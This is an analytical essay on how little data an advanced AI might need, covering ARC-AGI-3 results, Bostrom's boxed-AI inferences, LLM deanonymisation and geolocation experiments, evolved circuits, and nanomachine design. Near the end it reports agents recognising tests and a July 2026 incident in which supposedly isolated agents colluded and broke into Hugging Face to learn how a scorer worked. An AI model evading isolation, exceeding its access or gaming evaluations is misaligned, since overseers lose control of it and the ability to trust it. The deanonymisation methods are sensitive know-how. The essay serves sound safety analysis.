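Besides what it learns in pretraining, a language model can learn a task from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This can work with very little data, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and the learning doesn't last beyond the conversation.

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web. In 2023 a group that included the linguist who wrote its grammar tested whether models could learn to translate it from reference materials in the prompt. The score, chrF, measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a correct one, from 0 to 100. One person learned from the same materials for comparison:

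| Direction | Best model | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

A year later Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in all the materials at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them. The materials came to about 250,000 tokens, and a frontier model is pretrained on several million times as many.

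Before it was given the book, the model had already been trained on English, hundreds of other languages and a lot of linguistics, so it did not learn language from the book alone. The human learner had also been speaking for decades. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam later found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and their translations, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models relied more on matching new sentences to similar examples than on applying grammatical rules as a linguist would.

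The builders of a boxed AI may look at the small amount of data in its prompt and overlook the enormous amount it was trained on.

### Games without instructions

The Kalamang test allows a model to use what it has read. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games that a player has to learn from scratch. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI series, wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. The player gets a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but no rules, stated goal or points along the way (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to try the actions to find out what they do, then guess what counts as winning.

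The designers tried to limit the useful background to what they call core knowledge, basic ideas such as objects and counting. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, and people solved every game.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula, which divides the number of human actions by the number of AI actions and squares the result:

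level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 100 scores 1 per cent for the level, one that needs 14 scores 51 per cent, and one that needs 6 scores 100 per cent, the maximum. Later levels count for more.

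The test counts only actions that change the game, and the AI may think for as long as it likes between them. It therefore measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computation it uses. This fits Yudkowsky's claim well, since the superintelligence he describes has little data but plenty of time.

At the launch every frontier model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with software that people had written for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The scores then rose very quickly:

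| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Opus 4.6 figure is a revision from April, and the May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The standard-harness figures from October onwards come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. When the best score was still 7.8 per cent, the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extended the trend and guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year, which they did when using their providers' memory features.

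A model could score 62.7 per cent by solving every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human, or by matching the human on about five-eighths of the test and failing the rest.

### Why 99.9 per cent is a different result

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and an OpenAI feature called compaction condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

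The difference is like that between playing a game with a normal memory and playing it with amnesia and a notebook. How long the model thought about each move mattered much less than what it remembered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. In the Standard harness it scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort and 17.5 per cent at low effort.

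The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same conditions. TNW notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared scores from two different tests when they set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that memory could raise the older model's score. Sol scored 38.3 per cent when its reasoning was kept between moves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That was probably on the public games, where Sol's official score was 13.3 per cent.

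The adapter result seems more relevant to how much experience a machine needs, because people keep their memories between moves and the adapter gives the model no information about the games. Chollet made a similar distinction, saying that general settings available to every customer were fair but software written for the benchmark was not.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player of ten. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

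Zeng and colleagues got high scores from weaker models with software that has a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. They report about 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, though ARC Prize has not verified this. They also ran the stronger model again on games that went badly and kept the higher score. Like EfficientZero, the system makes up for limited experience by practising in its own model of the game.

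ARC Prize does not consider Astra an artificial general intelligence. The games are small and closed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A scientist working with noisy instruments has a harder problem, as the altered-world tests showed.

### Why the amount is falling

People who accept all of these results still disagree about what they mean. Yudkowsky's view that even the best human scientists are nowhere near the theoretical limit leaves plenty of room for improvement. Q Labs' work fits this view, and so does Astra's record against the median human, which shows that human efficiency is not the limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called the model a step change in "how efficiently it learns" to solve new environments. If this view is right, machines should need less and less data as algorithms and computing power improve,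 even for problems that look nothing like their training.

The easiest improvements may come first, though. DQN used data so inefficiently that a 500-fold improvement only brought machines to about the human level after two hours of play. Another 500-fold improvement would mean learning an Atari game from about thirteen seconds of play, and some games have rules that don't come up in that time.

Others think that sample efficiency always comes from knowledge the learner gathered elsewhere. The commenter Caledonian made an early version of this argument about Einstein, and the Berkeley platform game supports it. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, shows that the knowledge doesn't have to come from training data. It describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules, guided by ideas about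 objects and patterns that Case and Danger wrote in by hand. The program solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, in about 30 seconds of computing per task. That is far below the best models but on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest.

On this view, models should learn quickly when a problem resembles something in their training and slowly when it doesn't. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found signs of this in Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in a puzzle with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them from playing that game. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the model before it. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3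 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Ning's result fits that explanation, though he can't tell what the training data contained.

Prior knowledge is the strongest objection to treating ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning from nothing. It doesn't explain the efficiency of EfficientZero, which had not been trained on any other game. Prior knowledge probably accounts for a large part of the efficiency of language models and a much smaller part of the improvement in Atari agents.

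Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that current models generalise much worse than people do. In an interview in November 2025 he said that evolution might explain the difference for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, and that machines could have it too.

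ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* took a similar position in April 2026, describing a gap between what people and AI could learn. On this view, models should do well in the formats their makers have trained for and badly in the next one. The smaller models still behave like this. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3. The largest models have since closed the gap, at least in ARC-AGI-3's games, so anyone who holds this view now needs a harder test to support it.

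Sutskever's argument also gives some support to Yudkowsky's. If people learn mathematics efficiently without help from evolution, then a better learning method exists, and human brains are unlikely to be the best possible version of it. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require finding new ideas as well as applying known ones.

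## Could a system work out its makers' psychology and its own hardware?

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to work out how a small game behaves. A boxed AI would face a harder puzzle, because it could study its makers and its hardware only through what its makers had put in the box. The best-known argument that this might be enough is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a passage about "stunting", which means limiting a system's intellect or its access to information.

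### What the makers leave in the box

In Bostrom's example of an AI that has only facts about peptide chemistry, the AI could still infer how advanced its makers' science is and what instruments they must own. If the data had ten thousand entries on insulin and three on the peptides in frog skin, the AI might also guess that the compilers suffer from a disease involving insulin. From the instruments, it could infer the factories that made them, and then the kind of brains and societies that run factories.

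The system could also examine itself, since its source code reflects its designers' choices and its circuits have physical characteristics. If it had to rely on reflection alone, it might imagine different laws of physics, the planets that would form under each, and the life and societies that would develop there. It could then consider what precautions those societies would take with an AI and how those precautions could fail.

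He doesn't work through an example of any of these inferences, and he presents most of them as possibilities. That is enough for his purpose, which is to stop developers from relying on a system's ignorance as their main safeguard. He thinks that limits on hardware or on particular abilities could still help during development, if developers judge them well. If the limits are too loose, the system might find a way to make itself more intelligent, and if they are too strict, it is an ordinary program.

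A system that reasoned from physics to societies would probably reach only generalities, such as that evolved creatures are likely to avoid injury, and that creatures who build an AI they don't trust are likely to lock it up. It couldn't deduce the name, mood or weaknesses of the person on duty from physics, because these depend on accidents of history. To learn them, it would need data that would have been different if somebody else had been on duty.

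### How much a falling rock reveals about the person filming it

A commenter on *That Alien Message* doubted that a film of a falling rock would reveal human psychology. Someone replied that the correlation between the two might not be exactly zero, since the laws of physics limit what minds can be made of and the makers' choice of what to show is itself a clue. But the replier accepted that an AI would need more direct evidence, ideally answers to its own questions, before it could manipulate anyone.

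A film can be correlated with its makers' minds and still be almost useless for working out their psychology. Most of the connection runs through intermediate facts, such as what sort of eyes the makers have. If the film is related to their psychology only through their eyes, a reasoner can't learn more about their psychology from the film than from a complete description of the eyes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all camera-building species are trusting and the rest are suspicious, but that 55 per cent of those with three-colour vision are trusting. A film that proves the makers see three colours raises the probability that they are trusting from 50 to 55 per cent, which is about seven thousandths of a bit of information. A sharper film of the same rock would add nothing to this, because the reasoner already knows that the makers see three colours.

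Some of what developers put in a box reveals much more about them. If they ask for a drug against Alzheimer's disease, the system can infer that they grow old, value their memories and haven't found such a drug themselves. Source code usually contains names and comments that programmers wrote for their colleagues, and round numbers such as 100 and 1,000 hint at a species with ten fingers. A typed message reveals its language and perhaps the writer's education, patience and opinion of the reader. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans conclude that the aliens are slow-witted largely from the lessons the aliens choose to give them.

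A reasoner can learn far more from such traces if it already knows about human beings. A mind that had never heard of fingers could notice the round numbers without connecting them to hands, though it might eventually think of that explanation.

### What a language model already knows

Language models learn about people and computers from training text that includes novels, arguments, advice columns, psychology textbooks and hardware manuals, so a model doesn't need to deduce from a peptide database that its makers have hospitals.

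In *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader proposed a list of forbidden subjects, including chip design and programming languages, and a filter to delete any trace of them before the AI could learn from it. He thought that a moderately superintelligent system without this knowledge would need several weeks to learn how to break into computers, even if it reached the internet. Another reader doubted the plan, arguing that understanding the kind of structure found in programs is probably essential to general intelligence. Developers have since trained their models on enormous amounts of code instead.

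The remaining question about Yudkowsky's psychology claim is whether a system that knows a lot about people in general can work out facts about one person, place or situation from a small sample. Researchers have measured this. It can work because 33 bits of information are enough to identify one person among everyone alive, and ordinary facts quickly add up to that many.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two older results on how little data it takes to single out a person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex single out 87 per cent of Americans. A later study found that four points in space and time single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

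A rough calculation shows why Sweeney's figure is so high. About 30,000 postcodes, 29,000 birth dates and two sexes give 1.74 billion combinations, or about seven for each person in a population of roughly 250 million. If people were spread evenly over the combinations, the chance that nobody else shared yours would be about 87 per cent. They aren't spread evenly, so the exact match with Sweeney's figure is partly luck.

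### Personal details from ordinary comments

The best-known early experiment with language models comes from ETH Zurich. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income, which took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. They could search the web for the harder labels and could always see which forum a comment came from, while the models had only the comments.

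One commenter complained about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. Picking out a city of five million people from the whole world takes between ten and eleven bits. The words "hook turn" supplied most of them, but only because the model already knew about Melbourne's traffic.

The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4's first guess about a writer's personal details matched the human label 84.6 per cent of the time. With three guesses, the best result was about 95 per cent. Staab and colleagues estimate that a model needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that people did, or 28 minutes instead of 112 hours. Even after standard software removed explicit personal details, models could still use clues such as regional slang.

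The headline figure mixes easy questions with difficult ones:

- 311 of the 1,184 labels, or 26 per cent, concern the writer's sex, which a coin toss would get right half the time.
- The labellers put 872 labels, or 74 per cent, in the two easiest of their five levels of difficulty, and only 89 in the two hardest.
- The profiles came from 381 forums that the researchers had chosen because people were likely to mention personal details there.
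- The labels are the researchers' own inferences. If a writer's comments misled both the researchers and the model, the model would score a point for being wrong.

The experiment is good evidence that a 2023 model could infer what a text leaves unstated about as well as a careful person, and much faster. The survey draws the same conclusion and notes that the risk is not unique to language models. The experiment gives no evidence that the model could make inferences people couldn't.

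### Finding the author

Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could go from knowing details about somebody, such as that they are a 40-year-old teacher in Melbourne, to knowing who they are. They tested this mostly on people whose identity was already public. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person, for between one and four dollars per person.

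The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for nearly all of the others, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of these 33. The researchers could not be certain which answers were right, but they judged nine to be correct. In the other two cases, the interview partly contradicted the named person's academic profile. A scientist's past projects are a particularly strong clue, since few other people may have worked on the same thing.

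A larger experiment avoided web search because it is hard to tell how much the search engine contributes. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Singling out one account from 89,000 takes about 16.4 bits of information. For each profile, a program first selected the 100 accounts with the most similar summaries. Language models then chose the most plausible match, or none, and gave a confidence level. The researchers could lower the share of mistakes by accepting only confident matches, but they then identified fewer people.

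| Method | Share found when 90% of matches are right | Share found when 99% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Older method using lists of attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of summaries only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity, then reasoning by a language model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Both of the newer methods used the same summaries, so the extra reasoning step raised the share found at the strictest standard tenfold without any more data. Reasoning made up for limited evidence in this case, but the summaries covered everything a person had posted on the forum, which can be a lot of writing.

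One experiment tested how well researchers could match film fans' online profiles from very little evidence. They split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two artificial profiles each, one from the largest film forum and one from smaller ones. They kept only opinions about films and tried to match the profiles. While keeping nine in ten of their matches correct, they could match 3.1 per cent of the users who had mentioned one film in both profiles, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

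Matching one user among 9,781 takes 13.3 bits. If one user in fifty has mentioned a certain film, finding it in both halves of a user's data supplies 5.6 bits. Three such films would be enough if tastes were independent, but people who like one obscure horror film tend to like others. A film that half of the users have mentioned supplies only one bit. For most users, the two halves had too few bits in common, so better reasoning could not have matched them all.

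Lermen and colleagues believe the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly make the work cheaper. They admit that people who link their accounts to their real names may care less about anonymity than most, and so may be easier to find. Some models were probably trained on Reddit and Hacker News posts, but the researchers point out that more reasoning effort improved the results, which memory alone would not explain.

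### When almost nobody is on the list

In these experiments the right person was always on the list, which a real investigator can't assume. Suppose a method correctly names half of the authors who are on the list and wrongly names someone for 1 per cent of those who aren't. If half of 1,000 anonymous authors are on the list, the method gives 250 right names and 5 wrong ones. If only one in a thousand is, the same method applied to 100,000 authors gives 50 right names and 999 wrong ones, so fewer than one name in twenty is correct.

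Lermen and colleagues estimated how their results would change with the proportion of authors who have a match. They report that even if only one author in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their method would find about 9 per cent of the people who had one, and 90 per cent of its answers would be right. From this they conjecture that such methods would work in difficult real settings.

The evidence for that figure is thin. Among a million authors, 100 would have a match and the method would find 9 of them. To keep 90 per cent of its answers right, it could give a wrong name for only one of the other 999,900. The researchers tested it on only 5,000 authors without a match. Even if it had named no one for any of them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would mean about 600 wrong names in a million authors and only 1.5 per cent of the names being right.

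The same arithmetic would apply to a superintelligence, though better judgement would lower its error rate. It would do best when there are few candidates. A boxed AI trying to guess which of twelve engineers is typing needs fewer than four bits of information, which a few messages might well supply if it already knew something about each engineer.

### A place from one photograph

In 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave a photograph of a beach to o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The photograph showed little except sand, waves, a kite and a grey sky. Some people suspected that the model had used hidden data in the file or remembered where Piper lived.

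Scott Alexander tested this in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by giving o3 six pictures to locate. GeoGuessr is a game in which players guess where a Google Street View picture was taken. The first picture came from Street View, and the rest were old photographs of his own that weren't online. He copied a screenshot of each into a drawing program to remove hidden data, and flipped the pictures to make them harder to match with stored images. He also used Piper's very long prompt, which she said improved the results.

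| Photograph | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, empty plain | Near Amistad, by the border of Texas and New Mexico | The right region, but 110 miles off when he asked for a point |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Kala Pattar, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, Nepal, which was right |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
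| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| Patch of brown river | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi |
| House with its lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Nepalese rocks are the most impressive result. The model gave a margin of 8 km, and a circle of that radius covers about one part in 740,000 of the world's land. Picking out that circle would take 19.5 bits of information if all land were equally likely. But the spot is near the route to Everest base camp, where trekkers take many photographs, and people seldom photograph rocks in most of the world's mountains, so fewer bits had to come from the picture itself. It is still hard to see how most people could have found that information in it.

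o3 failed to place the student's room. It could date the room to between 2000 and 2007 (Alexander thinks he took the picture around 2005) but had almost nothing to connect it with a particular campus. For the river picture, o3 ranked the Mekong fourth among its guesses, then moved it to first when Alexander said the picture was from 2008. The water in the picture was brown, and o3 had expected the bluer Mekong of recent years, so the date explained the mismatch. Even then, o3 placed the scene near Phnom Penh, about 1,100 km from the right spot.

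o3 did worse on the house than on the empty plain, although the picture of the house had far more detail. It put the chance that the house was within 15 km of its guess in Minnesota at about 40 per cent, and the chance that it was in Michigan or neighbouring Ontario at only about 10 per cent. Alexander looked up the street o3 had suggested and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood. American suburbs of the same period look alike, so the picture probably left several states almost equally likely.

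### Whether this is a glimpse of superhuman inference

Alexander presents his test as evidence in a dispute about superintelligence. Some people expect it to do things that look like magic. They compare us to a chimp that feels safe in a tree because it can't imagine a ladder or a helicopter. Others reply that people can imagine far more than they can build, so a superintelligence might only do things we have already thought of. Alexander writes that watching o3 was the first time he felt like the chimp looking at the helicopter.

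After writing up his test, Alexander found a comparison that made o3 look less extraordinary. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, had played five rounds against the same model, as the programmer Simon Willison reports on his blog (Willison, 2025). Patterson had the better guess in three rounds, but o3 won narrowly because its guesses in the other two were much closer than his. Alexander doubts that this settles the matter, because Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt and many of his pictures were easy enough that Alexander himself could often get within 50 miles.

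The objection about the prompt is now much weaker. Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, compared results on a set of photographs with and without the prompt and found no improvement. He also found that models released after o3 did worse at the task. The benchmark was small and used public-domain pictures, some of which may have been in the models' training data, although he argues that the models would then have scored better. Still, newer models evidently aren't automatically better at inferring places.

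Alexander's readers also had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* describes one who tried five photographs. One guess was exactly right, one got the right country, two were in the wrong part of the Mediterranean, and one was on the wrong continent even after a hint. In another picture, of a French square, o3 worked out the country from small details of the cars and road markings, but struggled to read a shop name that was partly hidden in two places. The reader thought anyone would have read it at once.

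Alexander thinks that o3 uses clues people can understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky, and can't solve pictures that contain too few of them. This reassures him slightly, though he wonders whether he is only getting used to something that would have astonished him a few weeks earlier. His worry is fair, but the results fit the pattern in the other experiments. The model can infer more from a patch of grass than most of us can because it has seen an enormous number of places. The close-up of the lawn suggests that this advantage shrinks quickly when a picture contains few clues.

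These experiments don't set an upper limit on what a much better system could find in the same pictures, because nobody knows how much information about its location a photograph of a lawn contains. An expert botanist could perhaps have ruled out the Pacific Northwest from the blades of grass, and a superintelligence would be at least as good as the botanist.

### Two circuits that exploited their surroundings

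A system that tried to study its own circuitry, as Bostrom suggests, would learn little from the results of its calculations, because different chips produce the same results. Chips differ in physical side effects, such as how long an operation takes or how often a memory cell fails, and a program can learn about these only by measuring them.

A language model can draw on the hardware manuals in its training data instead of deducing its hardware from very little evidence. It can guess that it runs on graphics processors in a data centre, since almost all large models do. If it can use a computer, it may be able to look up the details.

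People who think a machine could exploit its hardware in unexpected ways often cite an experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a chip whose wiring can be changed by software, restricted the circuit to a corner of 100 cells, and gave it no clock to help it measure time. The wiring was specified by 1,800 bits.

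A computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, played the tones and scored how well the output separated them. It then made a new generation by mixing and slightly altering the best strings. After about 5,000 generations, the output separated the tones perfectly.

The circuit distinguished waves whose cycles lasted a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second, even though signals passed through its cells in a few billionths of a second. Some cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them, so they must have acted on their neighbours in some other physical way. The same wiring worked less well in another part of the chip, and the circuit worked properly only within a temperature range of about 10 °C.

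Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, described a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used an evolutionary search to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the successful circuits turned out to be picking up radio waves from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial, and amplifying them instead of generating its own signal.

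According to the archived encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom compares such searches to MacGyver, the television hero who improvises with whatever is at hand, and takes them as a reason to doubt that anyone could reliably isolate a superintelligence. His doubt is reasonable, because an engineer who checked only the intended connections of either circuit would have missed what mattered.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that a system could deduce such effects. Neither search represented radios or temperature. Each kept whatever scored well and needed a great many trials on the real equipment. Thompson's search ran 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, which makes 250,000 trials, or about 139 for every bit of the wiring. Each trial used ten half-second tones, so playing the tones alone took about two weeks. A search on a simulated chip could not have found the same trick unless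 the programmer had included the physical effects behind it.

So a machine can exploit its hardware without understanding it, if it can try things repeatedly and see the results. Its keepers can limit this by limiting the trials, which is different from limiting its knowledge. Trials can also be dangerous for the experimenter. In the alien story, the humans suspect that their universe is a program and decide not to look for bugs in it, because they might shut themselves down. Thompson's search didn't carry this risk because it ran on a separate computer, where a bad circuit could not harm it.

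### Recognising a test

A system could also try to infer whether it is dealing with a real user or with somebody testing it. The test writer's choice of problem leaves clues. The story may be a little too neat, or the opportunity to misbehave too convenient. Language models' training data also includes many published tests and discussions of them.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from ordinary use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on chats.

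Anthropic reported another measurement in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests. The model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so the share of conversations in which it did could be higher. Both figures come from models that several newer generations have replaced.

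Base rates matter here too. A model with a score of 0.83 could flag 80 per cent of tests and 30 per cent of real conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, only about one in 375 of the conversations it flags will be a test. Inside a laboratory, where most conversations may be tests, almost every flag would be right, but a model that assumed every conversation was a test would also usually be right.

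A system can recognise a test more easily than it can work out how the testers will score it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

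The agents already knew a great deal about tests in general, but they lacked particular facts about this one. Its designers had decided those facts, and many different scoring rules would have fitted the test equally well. If METR is right about the motive, the agents tried to find the facts by breaking in rather than by deducing them from the test.

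## Can reasoning replace experiments when something has to be built?

A system that has worked out a lot about its world still has to act on what it knows. In *That Alien Message*, the humans' decisive act is to design molecules that assemble themselves into tiny machines. They work from a few borrowed physics papers and their own simulations, and Yudkowsky doesn't mention any failed attempts.

He also proposed that this could happen in our world. A reader quotes his 2008 plan in a comment on the 2023 LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process*. The AI would learn to write DNA sequences whose proteins fold into shapes that do particular jobs. It would email the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround. The remaining steps are much like those in the story, and the first crude machine might receive its instructions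 as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.

One round of ordering and mixing takes about three days. If the first design works, the whole plan takes little longer than that. Ten designs, each based on how the last one failed, take a month, a hundred take ten months, and a thousand take more than eight years. Most of the disagreement about the plan is about how many rounds it would need.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's website, they point out that algae are already tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. They expect a good designer to beat evolution, because each step evolution takes toward a new design must itself be useful. As an example of what physics may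 allow, they cite an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. By his calculation, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells.

They accept that something can be physically possible and still be beyond an early superintelligence. Their best guess is that it could build such machines, because the work seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and the testing needn't take long. They add that the book's argument doesn't depend on this guess, and its takeover scenario doesn't use the machines.

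Algae show that self-copying machines can exist, but evolution found them through an immense number of trials. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that a first idea for a very novel and complex design will almost certainly run into problems somewhere. Freitas, for example, calculated an upper limit on how fast self-copying machines could consume the biosphere, but he relied on a false assumption about radiation shielding from an earlier book, so the machines could be faster than he thought. Errors like this can persist in a careful design when nobody builds it.

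### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, attacked a version of the 2008 plan within months. In *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium, he used "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the literature, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Many of them would take months or years, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than life, but researchers have to check them against living things, which also takes time.

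Kelly expects a superintelligence to speed up science considerably and to ask questions no human would ask, but he denies that discoveries would come instantly, whether in the first hour or the first year.

He is right about cells and colliders, but he underrates how much can be learned from published papers. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil changes the blood and another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, but the idea still had to be tested, and a small clinical trial three years later found that it did help some patients. Nobody knows how many such connections remain unnoticed in published papers, and a system that had read all of them would be well placed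 to find out.

### Could the first design work?

The LessWrong post makes a narrower argument than Kelly's, limited to machines that resemble nothing in biology. It concedes that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than we need, but argues that the data on such machines mostly don't exist yet. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because the manufacturers have tested every chip on it, but nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines.

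One commenter in the discussion argues that people need to experiment so much largely because they make so many mistakes in reasoning, and that a mind that made far fewer could go much further between tests. Suppose a design involves 1,000 decisions and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. If each decision has a 99.99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right rises to about 90 per cent.

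Better reasoning reduces mistakes, but a decision can also go wrong because it depends on a quantity nobody has measured. A flawless reasoner who has to guess 100 such quantities, with a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, gets them all right only 37 per cent of the time. The replier suggests coping with this by giving the machine several ways to do each job. If each of 100 jobs can be done in two independent ways, each with a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance that every job gets done rises to 99 per cent. The gain disappears if both ways rely on the same false assumption.

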